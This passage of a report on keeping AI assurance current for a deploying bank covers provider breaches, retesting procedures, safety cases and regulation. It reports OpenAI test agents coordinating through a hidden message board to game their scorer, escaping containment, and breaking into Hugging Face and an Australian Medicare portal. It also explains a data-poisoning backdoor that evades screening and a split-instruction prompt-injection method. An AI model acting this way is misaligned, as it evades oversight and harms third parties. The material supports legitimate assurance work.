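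Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said it never reached customers' conversations, Claude's replies, source code or model weights. It also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) added that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

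Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the episode's implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to report everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Each company has a commercial interest in its version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic sells a service that customers have to trust. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, gave the most useful outside opinion after reviewing Cathedral's draft report for The Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story.

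On either version, a bank that uses Claude could rely on its test results, because nobody had touched the model. But Cathedral reached business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic account records. A criminal with the same access could use them to write a convincing message to the bank in Anthropic's name. The bank also can't check whether it runs the same vulnerable software, because neither company has named the vendors.

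An insider can breach a provider's security without exploiting a software flaw. 凤凰网 also reports that the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee that month on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere with a model before it is finished. In data poisoning, someone adds training examples that link a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, to a behaviour of the attacker's choice. If this works, the model has a backdoor and behaves normally until the trigger appears. The bank's 500 questions would almost certainly not contain the trigger, so the model could answer them all correctly. Even three million ordinary questions might not reveal the backdoor, since the rule of three doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses.

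A buyer of training data might try to screen each batch by training a small model on it and checking the model for odd behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) describes a way for poisoned data to pass such a check. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers and the hidden behaviour was answering in German. A model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added clean lists, the backdoor appeared, and adding more made it stronger. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest with a mixture and almost absent when the data were all clean or all poisoned.

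Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In its most basic form, suppose training has to explain the behaviour as a sum of two influences, a for the task (writing lists) and b for the trigger. Every poisoned example has the task, the trigger and the behaviour, so

a + b = 1

Many values of a and b fit this equation, and training tends to settle on those that credit the task. A clean example has the task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour, which adds

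a = 0

Now b has to be 1, and the trigger alone controls the behaviour. The clean examples have ruled out the innocent explanation.

The models were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated training data weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Large providers train on much unrelated data, so the result is not evidence that commercial models have backdoors of this kind. But it does make it less reassuring when a supplier says that each batch looked harmless alone, or that only a small share came from unchecked sources. The bank could complete the backdoor itself by fine-tuning a model on a purchased dataset along with its own clean records.

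### Harm from a provider's own tests

A provider can cause harm without any outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but some had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible. Looking for a way to cheat, they found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. They then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform from which companies download AI models.

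METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had at first described the models as trying to get the test's solutions.

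METR's account is the best independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it has limits. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though METR states that it noted in the text any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation didn't cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

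In the other case, an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, in June. OpenAI found this in mid-August during a review of older activity prompted by the Hugging Face attack, and told the government in September. The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report, Dubach's account of Hugging Face's notices, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch.

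| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a deployer could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package store; an OpenAI team notices at about this time | Nothing |
| 18 June | An agent gets into the Medicare portal | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security alert at OpenAI; staff let the test run on | Nothing |
| 5 July | A second alert; OpenAI takes the package store offline, and testing resumes two days later | Nothing |
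| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | An intruder had reached some internal data and credentials; effects on customers unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The cause, in outline |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the Medicare breach | Nothing |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report | How the agents worked together, and why |
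| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian government | Nothing |
| 24 September | The Australian prime minister announces the breach | That it had happened 98 days earlier |

A bank that downloaded models from Hugging Face could not have known of the attack until it was announced on 16 July, five days after the compromise began. OpenAI had seen warning signs seven weeks before the announcement, but its report says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand what the message board meant. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

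The incident had little practical effect on a bank that was only OpenAI's customer. OpenAI reported no impact on customers' data or on its products, so the bank's test results for its own assistant still held. But the bank learned that OpenAI's containment had failed and that OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after an alert. Those failures are a good reason to reconsider how much sensitive data to send to OpenAI, though no test of the assistant could have revealed them.

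OpenAI and the Australian government still disagree about what the agent did. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in September. Neither side has evidence that the agent reached personal records. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports Albanese's anger at the delay in notifying Australia.

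OpenAI emailed the government 84 days after the breach. It took roughly 58 days to discover the breach and about 26 more to tell anyone in the government. OpenAI has said it wanted to send a complete account and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But prompt notice would have cut the delay by less than a third, and only better monitoring could have cut the rest. The government was slow too. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency responsible for the portal took 11 days after reading it to contact OpenAI for details.

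### Many firms on one model

Each of these incidents began at one company. A flaw in a widely used model can affect all its customers at once. In ICAEW's *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025), Franki Hackett, who leads on audit data and ethics at the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, warned of over-reliance on vendors and said that a few foundation-model companies might dominate the market.

Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of a serious failure this year because of a flaw in its model. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, whether the banks use ten independent models or all use the same one. With independent models, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. With a shared model, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail and a 95% chance that none do.

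| | Ten independent models | Ten models with one shared supplier | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 40% | 34% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten fail | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1% | 5% |

The middle column assumes a 1% chance that a flaw at a shared supplier, such as a cloud host or a software library, affects all ten banks. The rest of each bank's 5% risk is independent. The shared flaw makes a joint failure about 100 billion times as likely as in the first column. Real models resemble the middle column more than the first, because their developers use much of the same software and some attacks work on several models, so different brand names are weak evidence that the risks are separate.

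Each bank faces a 5% risk in every column, so no bank gains much by choosing an unpopular model. Their regulator should care a great deal about how many banks share a model, since customers can go to another bank if one assistant fails but not if all ten do. The comparison also assumes that every model is equally risky. If the popular model had a 1% chance of failure and the less popular ones 5%, sharing the popular model would cut the expected number of failures from 0.5 to 0.1. A large provider can spend more on security, and its repairs to a hosted model reach every customer. Whether the banks should share a model depends on how much worse ten simultaneous failures would be than ten separate ones.

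Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, have raised a similar concern in the United States. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use them. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

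The report also explains that the models are appealing because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. If a bank runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no provider can change or retire its copy, and customers' questions need not leave the bank. But the bank has to do the security work itself, and the developer's fixes don't reach its copy automatically.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also downloads any backdoor in them. American open models carry the same risk, unless the developer lets outsiders examine the training data. A rule based on country of origin addresses the fear that a foreign government might influence a developer, but it does little about accidental poisoning of training data or the dependence of many firms on one model.

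### What a supplier's documents cover

The bank can't inspect its provider's offices, so it asks for documents. Besides the ISO 42001 certificate for AI management, it may receive an ISO 27001 certificate for information security management and a SOC 2 report, which contains an outside auditor's findings on a service company's controls. These documents are useful, but each is limited in scope.

| Document | What it can show | What it can leave out |
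|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | The organisation has an audited system for managing security | Whether the certified part includes model training; flaws in a particular product |
| ISO 42001 certificate | The organisation has an audited process for managing AI risks | How the bank's model behaves |
| SOC 2 report | An auditor examined specified controls | Systems outside the scope; changes since the audit |
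| System card | Results of the provider's tests on a model | The provider's office software and suppliers; later incidents |

Scope is the easiest of these gaps to overlook. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to obtain the certificates and reports and check whether they cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A provider could hold a valid certificate that covers none of these. The guidelines also call for independent audits at least once a year, covering material changes such as a new model architecture. A provider that replaced its flagship model every 75 days, as OpenAI did this autumn, could release four or five between annual audits.

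A provider's own safety report can also be wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who used the February verdict in the spring was relying on a conclusion that the company later weakened.

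Even a sound document describes only the supplier. Hackett warned accountants about users who feel safe because they have signed up to ISO 27001 and buy from Microsoft. Hackett said that what matters is "the reality of how they're implementing the model in their own environment". A bank could buy from a highly secure provider and still give its AI assistant permission to read every customer's account. Christopher Thomas of the Alan Turing Institute said at the same event that customers can do very little to examine a foundation model, so they have to trust the supplier more than they would with a local model.

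### Reporting flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its developer privately, give the developer time to fix it, and then publish. OpenAI followed this practice on 6 July, when it told JFrog, which makes the package store, about the flaw its agents had exploited. Two days later, agents began exploiting a different flaw in the same product. The report could lead JFrog to repair the software, but it could not make the agents less ready to cheat.

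A flaw in a model's behaviour is harder to report this way. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one provider leaves the others exposed. Fixing the flaw may require retraining, which can make the model worse in other ways. Deployers also need to know about the flaw, because they may be able to remove a tool or add a filter while they wait for a fix. If the researcher publishes early to reach them, attackers will learn about it too.

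The Cathedral and Medicare cases show more practical gaps. Cathedral and Anthropic disagreed over whether the research had stayed within the rules, and such a dispute may make other researchers reluctant to report what they find. OpenAI had to work out whom to tell in Canberra and chose a public inbox. The warning did not reach other organisations with similar portals, which could have checked their own records if they had known in August.

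Public databases fill only part of the gap. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in one such database, includes an AI-generated explanation, based on a news article, of why the event counts as an incident. A database that depends on the press can help an assurer study past failures, but no one could have learned of the Medicare breach from it before the prime minister announced it.

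Disclosure can still do a lot of good. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. The Record notes that Anthropic's models used an internet connection someone had left open by mistake and took the real systems for part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Including the Medicare case, one disclosure led two companies to discover at least four earlier breaches they had missed.

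The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR's work at OpenAI shows why independent investigation is valuable and why leaving it voluntary is a problem. METR wrote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected how it drafted and redacted the report. It stands by its conclusions, but a deployer who reads them is relying on an investigator that needed the provider's permission to investigate.

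## How assurance is kept up to date

In adaptive assurance, the assurer works out which findings each change could affect, tests those again and keeps the rest. If the bank instead repeated its whole assessment after every change, it would rarely finish one round before the next began, while a yearly assessment could leave it relying for most of the year on results for a system it no longer runs.

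This requires records that many organisations don't have. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an AI agent that non-engineers had built for the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how the company would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody could answer.

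### A procedure for retesting

The procedure has five steps:

1. List everything the assistant depends on.
2. State each claim together with the conditions that would end its validity.
3. Monitor those conditions.
4. When one of them changes, retest the claims it affects.
5. Continue, restrict the assistant, or roll back to an earlier version.

The list of dependencies should cover more than software. Levy and Berger include permissions, schedules and people, and they treat an agent without a current owner as not ready for use, even if it works.

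Testers need to set a threshold in advance for claims about rates. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating whole AI systems, counts such a claim as supported only if both the score and its confidence bound meet the threshold. Under this rule, the bank's 490 correct answers out of 500 would not support a claim of 98% accuracy, because the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.4% (using a one-sided 95% bound). The bank could claim 96% instead, or keep the 98% claim and allow at most 4 errors in 500.

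To decide what to retest, Srivastava grades each change by size and each piece of evidence by how much it depends on the part that changed.

| Size of the change | Critical dependence | Relevant dependence | Peripheral dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Still holds | Still holds |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | Still holds |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support existing permission until a deadline, but it can't support new decisions. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim. If nobody has recorded what a piece of evidence depends on, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

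These grades are only as reliable as the judgement of the people who assign them. Claude Fable 5.1 looked like a minor update to Fable 5 but was far easier to persuade. The table would have required a retest where someone had marked the model as critical, but only a review where they had marked it as relevant.

A restriction has to block the harm as well as limit the number of people exposed. In Srivastava's invented example, a customer-service agent can issue refunds, and 3 of 20 planted notes got it to attempt one above its limit. At a bank, the equivalent would be a payment reference that triggers a card freeze. The company adds a separate check on its server to block over-limit refunds, then forces 60 attempts, none of which goes through. To limit the number of customers exposed, it then lets the agent handle only 5% of requests for 30 days.

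*Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) proposes making such restrictions automatic for AI agents that write software. When the evidence behind an agent's permissions lapses, the agent might still be allowed to prepare a change but not to release it.

Customers can roll back to an earlier model only while it is still available. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A customer who needed the old model in May could have used Amazon's copy, but would have had to check whether it behaved the same there.

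### Safety cases

A list of claims doesn't explain why they add up to a safe system. A safety case supplies that argument. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts, which the bank might fill in as follows:

- Objective: the assistant does not expose customers to an unacceptable risk of wrong fees, leaked data or fraud.
- Scope: one model snapshot with its current settings, for retail customers who ask about fees in English.
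- Argument: wrong answers are rare, and the bank's own software stops the assistant from reading other customers' accounts or acting on planted text.
- Evidence: the fee test, the attack results and the checks on the tools.

The reader should presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. A reviewer can also challenge the argument itself. For example, the bank's version doesn't cover a customer who follows bad advice about debt, and a perfect score on the fee test wouldn't change that.

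Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics objected that following design rules did not make companies think comprehensively about safety. In those industries, a finished design may stay the same for years. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company building on someone else's model lacks this stability, because the model can change outside the company's control.

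One remedy is to write an expiry condition into the case. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a case for an advanced model allows for one year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding and a certain amount of further training. Once developers or users exceed either allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

A dynamic safety case also attaches live measurements to individual claims. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls these safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold, and crossing it counts as evidence against the claim. Leading indicators, such as a rise in searches that return no document, give early warning. Lagging indicators, such as complaints from customers who paid the wrong fee, record harm that has already happened.

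Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn these measurements into a level of confidence. For r successes and s failures, they calculate belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u:

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

W is usually 2 and determines how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence arrives. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. The bank's 490 right and 10 wrong answers give a belief of 0.976, a disbelief of 0.020 and an uncertainty of 0.004.

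Simply adding new results to old ones makes the case slow to react. Suppose staff check 50 conversations next week and find 10 wrong answers. The totals become 530 right and 20 wrong, so belief falls only to 0.960, although a fifth of the new answers were wrong. Uncertainty also falls slightly because there are more data. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that moves some belief to disbelief as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold. Confidence then recovers gradually over periods without violations.

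The method was tested on a simulated car that had to detect traffic cones. The simulator had the position of every cone, so it could count the misses instantly. A real car doesn't have that information, and the bank doesn't know which answers are wrong until staff have marked a sample. The method also assumes that each period's results are independent, which would be false if one bad document caused errors for several weeks. Because of the penalty, the result is no longer an ordinary estimate of how often the system works, so it is better suited to prompting an investigation than to telling customers how safe the assistant is.

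### When to test again

Updating on a fixed schedule works even if nobody notices a change, which is useful when providers update their models without announcing it. But it can leave a risk model out of date during a burst of change and waste effort when little has happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed models of catastrophic AI risks. They did not agree on how often to update these models, but they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt updates and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough.

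The workshop's suggested events include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign and the failure of a core assumption. To use these events, the maintainers would record every assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence. The bank could do the same on a smaller scale, for example by recording the assumption in its attack tests that each planted instruction fits in one payment reference.

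Event rules fail if the assurer doesn't hear about the event. Measured thresholds can help because the system's behaviour triggers them. Abraham and Bucknall propose a mix for providers, with a different duty for each kind of change.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
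| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set distance | Update the documentation |
| Component | A new system prompt, filter, tool or routing rule | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

The component trigger covers many changes that rules about model weights would miss. But on its own, it would require only a log entry when a provider relaxes a filter. A full evaluation would follow only if the fixed refusal test happened to cover the questions that the filter used to block. Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative, so a regulator would still have to set the actual values.

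Developers already use both time intervals and thresholds in their own policies to decide when to reassess their systems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the rules in force that December. Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale) or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. It used calendar time for those improvements because Anthropic could not measure them precisely. The Korean company Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold.

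Most of these rules are triggered by greater capability, so they could miss a version that is no more capable than the last but refuses less often, like the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. The EU's Code of Practice is broader. It requires signatories to update a model's report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the model's risks, and less frequent refusals could qualify.

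Brundage and colleagues would check the elements that change faster more often. An auditor might examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor API behaviour and configuration continuously with automated tools. They add that the frequency of checks should not depend only on the speed of change. The bank may change the software behind its card freeze only once a year, but a fault there could lock thousands of customers out of their money, so a monthly test is reasonable.

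Srivastava separates four activities by what each can establish.

| Activity | When | What it establishes | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or permission expires | Whether both are still current | A quarterly check of the date on every claim |
| Continuous monitoring | From continuously to monthly | Whether a signal has crossed its threshold | A daily count of searches that return nothing |
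| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors still work | A script that requests a stranger's balance |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, incident or alarm | Whether particular evidence still holds | A rerun of fee questions after a price change |

The scheduled challenge is easy to neglect when the monitors raise no alerts, but the lack of alerts may mean that a monitor has stopped working. For the most serious risks, R-BED suggests checking signals daily, retesting safeguards monthly and limiting permission to 90 days. Srivastava calls these figures illustrative defaults and did not derive them from data.

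### Changes that need new approval

Classifying a change correctly matters more when the law is involved, because a company may need a new approval before it can continue. The EU AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification" applies mainly to high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether someone should get credit. A change after launch qualifies if the maker did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A company that makes such a change to someone else's high-risk system takes on the maker's legal duties.

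An assistant that answers questions about fees probably isn't high-risk under the Act. It could become high-risk if the bank let it assess who can afford an overdraft, even if the model and its code stayed the same. A register of technical changes would not include this change of purpose.

The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models instead use a compute threshold. A company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Abraham and Bucknall object that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and doesn't address many changes to a deployed system. Rewriting a system prompt or switching off a filter, for example, uses no training compute.

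The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of changes in advance. A medical device's maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices calls for three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
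2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria for acceptance.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will limit those risks.

For example, a company that makes a system for finding fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate. The company can release the retrained system without another application if it passes, but the plan doesn't cover releasing a system that fails or one that also looks for tumours. The EU Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch, as long as the maker documented the changes at the original assessment.

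This approach suits a device with one task, a known set of outputs and a maker that controls the updates. The bank doesn't control its provider's changes and can't describe them in advance. Testing is also harder to specify. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover a foundation model's abilities after training instead of designing them to a specification, so a new version could pass every agreed test and still do something that nobody thought to test for. Attackers can also make an agreed test inadequate even if the system doesn't change.

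A bank could still use a change control plan for the narrow parts of its assistant. It could approve routine fee updates in advance, provided that the assistant passes tests on the affected questions, or allow a new model to answer fee questions if it has no access to tools. A plan that approved any future model for any customer request would be too broad.

Bank supervisors offer less detailed guidance. Srivastava notes that US guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

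### Six weeks at the bank

This example uses invented figures to show how the procedure would work. In week 1, the bank tests its assistant in full and records four claims.

| Claim | What it depends on | Live indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Fees: the assistant answers at least 490 of 500 test questions correctly | Answering model, system prompt, search, fee documents | Errors in a weekly sample of conversations |
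| Search: it finds the right document for at least 98 of 100 questions | Search model, fee documents | Searches that return nothing |
| Planted text: an attacker with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios breaks no more than 2 | Answering model, filters, known attack methods | Replies with unapproved phone numbers |
| Tool limits: no request returns another customer's balance, and no planted text freezes a card | The bank's own software and permissions | Blocked requests |

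Four changes follow in the next four weeks. None of them affects more than two of the four claims.

| Claim | Week 2: point release | Week 3: alias change | Week 4: new injection method | Week 5: new fee documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Retest | Retest | Holds | Retest in part |
| Search | Holds | Retest | Holds | Retest in part |
| Planted text | Retest | Holds | Retest | Holds |
| Tool limits | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

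In week 2, the provider releases a new version of the answering model and keeps the old one available for 60 days. Customers are still using the old version, and none of the claims about it lapse. The bank has no evidence yet on how the new version handles fees or planted text, so it asks both versions the 500 questions and searches for new attacks on both. The new version answers 492 questions correctly and passes a non-inferiority test with a margin chosen beforehand. Attacks succeed against it in 2 of the 40 scenarios, the same number as for the old version.

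The bank then gives the new version to 5% of customers, or about 1,000 of its 20,000 conversations a day. After a week, an automatic check has found no unapproved phone number in 7,000 replies. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.04%, or 8 conversations a day if every customer had the new version, so the bank keeps the old version ready.

In week 3, the share of searches that return nothing rises from 2% to 4%. The rise is the same for customers on the old and new versions, so the point release isn't the cause. A separate small model turns customers' questions into search terms, and a developer had called it by an alias rather than a fixed version. When staff replay saved questions, the model produces different search terms than before. The search claim lapses, and so does the fee claim, because the answers depend on the documents the search finds.

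The bank rolls back from the alias to the dated snapshot it used before, then reruns the 100 search questions and the 500 fee questions. Both sets of results meet their thresholds, so the service continues. Staff also check conversations from the affected days, because restoring the model doesn't correct the wrong fees that customers have already read.

In week 4, researchers publish a way to split a malicious instruction across several payment references. The bank's system and its indicators haven't changed, but the claim about planted text covered only the methods known in week 1. With the new method, an attacker succeeds in 9 of the 40 scenarios on both versions, each time getting the assistant to recommend a fake support line. A script confirms that the tool limits still prevent the assistant from freezing a card.

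The old version is just as vulnerable, so rolling back would not help. The bank stops giving the assistant the text of payment references, which customers can still read elsewhere in the app. It also keeps the new version at 5%. Both restrictions stay until the attacker again breaks no more than 2 scenarios with the payment text restored.

In week 5, the bank abolishes its charge for euro payments and uploads a new fee schedule. The change affects 60 of the 500 questions, so staff correct the answer key for those 60 and then rerun them. They test the search and the answers separately, as Badagi and colleagues recommend. The search returns the old schedule for 9 of the 60 questions because someone left a copy in another folder. The model accurately repeats the old schedule, so testing the answers alone might have led staff to blame the model.

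Restoring the old documents would make every answer about euro payments wrong, so the bank sends questions about foreign payments to staff while it deletes the old copy. It then reruns the 60 questions, along with a sample of the other 440 in case the deletion removed something needed to answer them. When the answers pass, the assistant goes back to answering questions about foreign payments.

The bank has scheduled a full test in week 6, although no event requires one. Staff have made eight small edits to the system prompt since week 1. No edit lowered the score by more than one correct answer, so none crossed the bank's threshold for a retest. Together they have reduced the score on the old version from 490 to 484. The bank restores the original prompt, confirms that the score recovers, and reintroduces the useful edits with a full test of the combined prompt.

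The bank also tests its reviewers by slipping 20 known wrong answers into their weekly sample. They catch 15, or three-quarters. If they find three real errors in a typical week, the true number is probably about four, and the indicator's threshold has to allow for this.

### Where the procedure can fail

A provider that knows the test can optimise for it. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a company could keep its scores on the reference prompts steady while behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Under R-BED's table, a deployer's product manager who wants to launch quickly can also avoid work by calling a change a patch, or by marking the evidence as only peripherally dependent on it. Somebody outside the product team should therefore check these labels.

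More monitoring also produces more alarms. Levy and Berger warn that frequent checks shorten the delay before someone notices a fault, but increase cost and noise. Suppose an assistant has 30 indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm every day. One assistant produces a false alarm about every three days, but a company with 50 assistants gets about 15 a day. If each takes two hours to investigate, the company needs about four people working on them full time, and staff may start dismissing alarms unread. R-BED treats a signal that nobody reviews as unmonitored and passes the problem to a more senior decision-maker. The company can also reduce the number of alarms by checking low-risk assistants less often.

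There is no settled way to handle small changes that accumulate. R-BED doesn't model them and leaves each organisation to set its own limit on cumulative change. A full test against the original baseline catches gradual losses on the questions in that baseline, but the baseline becomes outdated as customers ask about new things. The bank needs to keep some old questions for comparison and add new ones to cover new topics.

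The list of dependencies will also be incomplete. The bank learned about its alias only because searches began to fail, and it might not have noticed if the new version had searched only slightly worse. Srivastava accepts that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Using AI to keep the record adds another dependency. Levy and Berger's prototype auditor is a language model, and they note that it could drift in the same ways as the agents it checks.

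There is little evidence that any of this reduces harm. Buhl and colleagues cite research that found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics have argued that safety cases can give false reassurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. The evidence for the newer proposals is weaker still. Levy and Berger's auditor reached the expected conclusion in all six of its test scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios and the expected conclusions themselves. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about R-BED, including whether teams can complete its records at an acceptable cost, but has tested none of them.

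No published field trial appears to have compared adaptive assurance with ordinary periodic testing. The closest evidence is observational. In the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, monitoring for missing and late inputs could have given early warning, but the study didn't test whether acting on such warnings would have helped patients.

A company with many similar assistants could test the procedure on a random half of them, after introducing the same harmless faults into all of them. Britto's proposed measures would suit this trial well. They include how often the procedure wrongly treats a system as assured, how many defects it finds, what it costs, and how long it takes to restore assurance after a change.

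## People, access and the power to delay a release

All this retesting requires staff. The bank's six weeks of work covered only one assistant. A company with 50 assistants would need far more people, and so would the outside firms and institutes that test the underlying models.

### A small workforce

The UK government counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. They employed about 12,500 people, an average of 24 each, and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms, which the bank might hire to check its assistant, make up only a small part of this market.

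The government projects that the assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year, doubling the market every 2.6 years. Keenable's count of language-model releases grew much faster until 2025, though its growth has since slowed. Neither figure measures the workload directly, because one release can require thousands of deployers to retest.

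Each worker added about £81,000 of value in 2024. At that rate, the projected market of £18.8 billion would also need about 230,000 people. Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Few assurance firms with 24 employees could meet that standard at a large AI developer.

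The government's roadmap of September 2025 identified four barriers to the growth of third-party assurance.

| Barrier | The problem | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Buyers can't easily tell good services from poor ones, and technical standards are still developing | A code of ethics, then professional certification |
| Skills | Firms struggle to find people who know machine learning, law and governance, and often train them in-house | A framework of skills and competencies |
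| Information access | Clients hold back data to protect trade secrets, or don't know what an assurer needs | A map of the information each service requires |
| Innovation | Researchers have few places to work together, and firms have weak incentives to invest | An £11 million fund |

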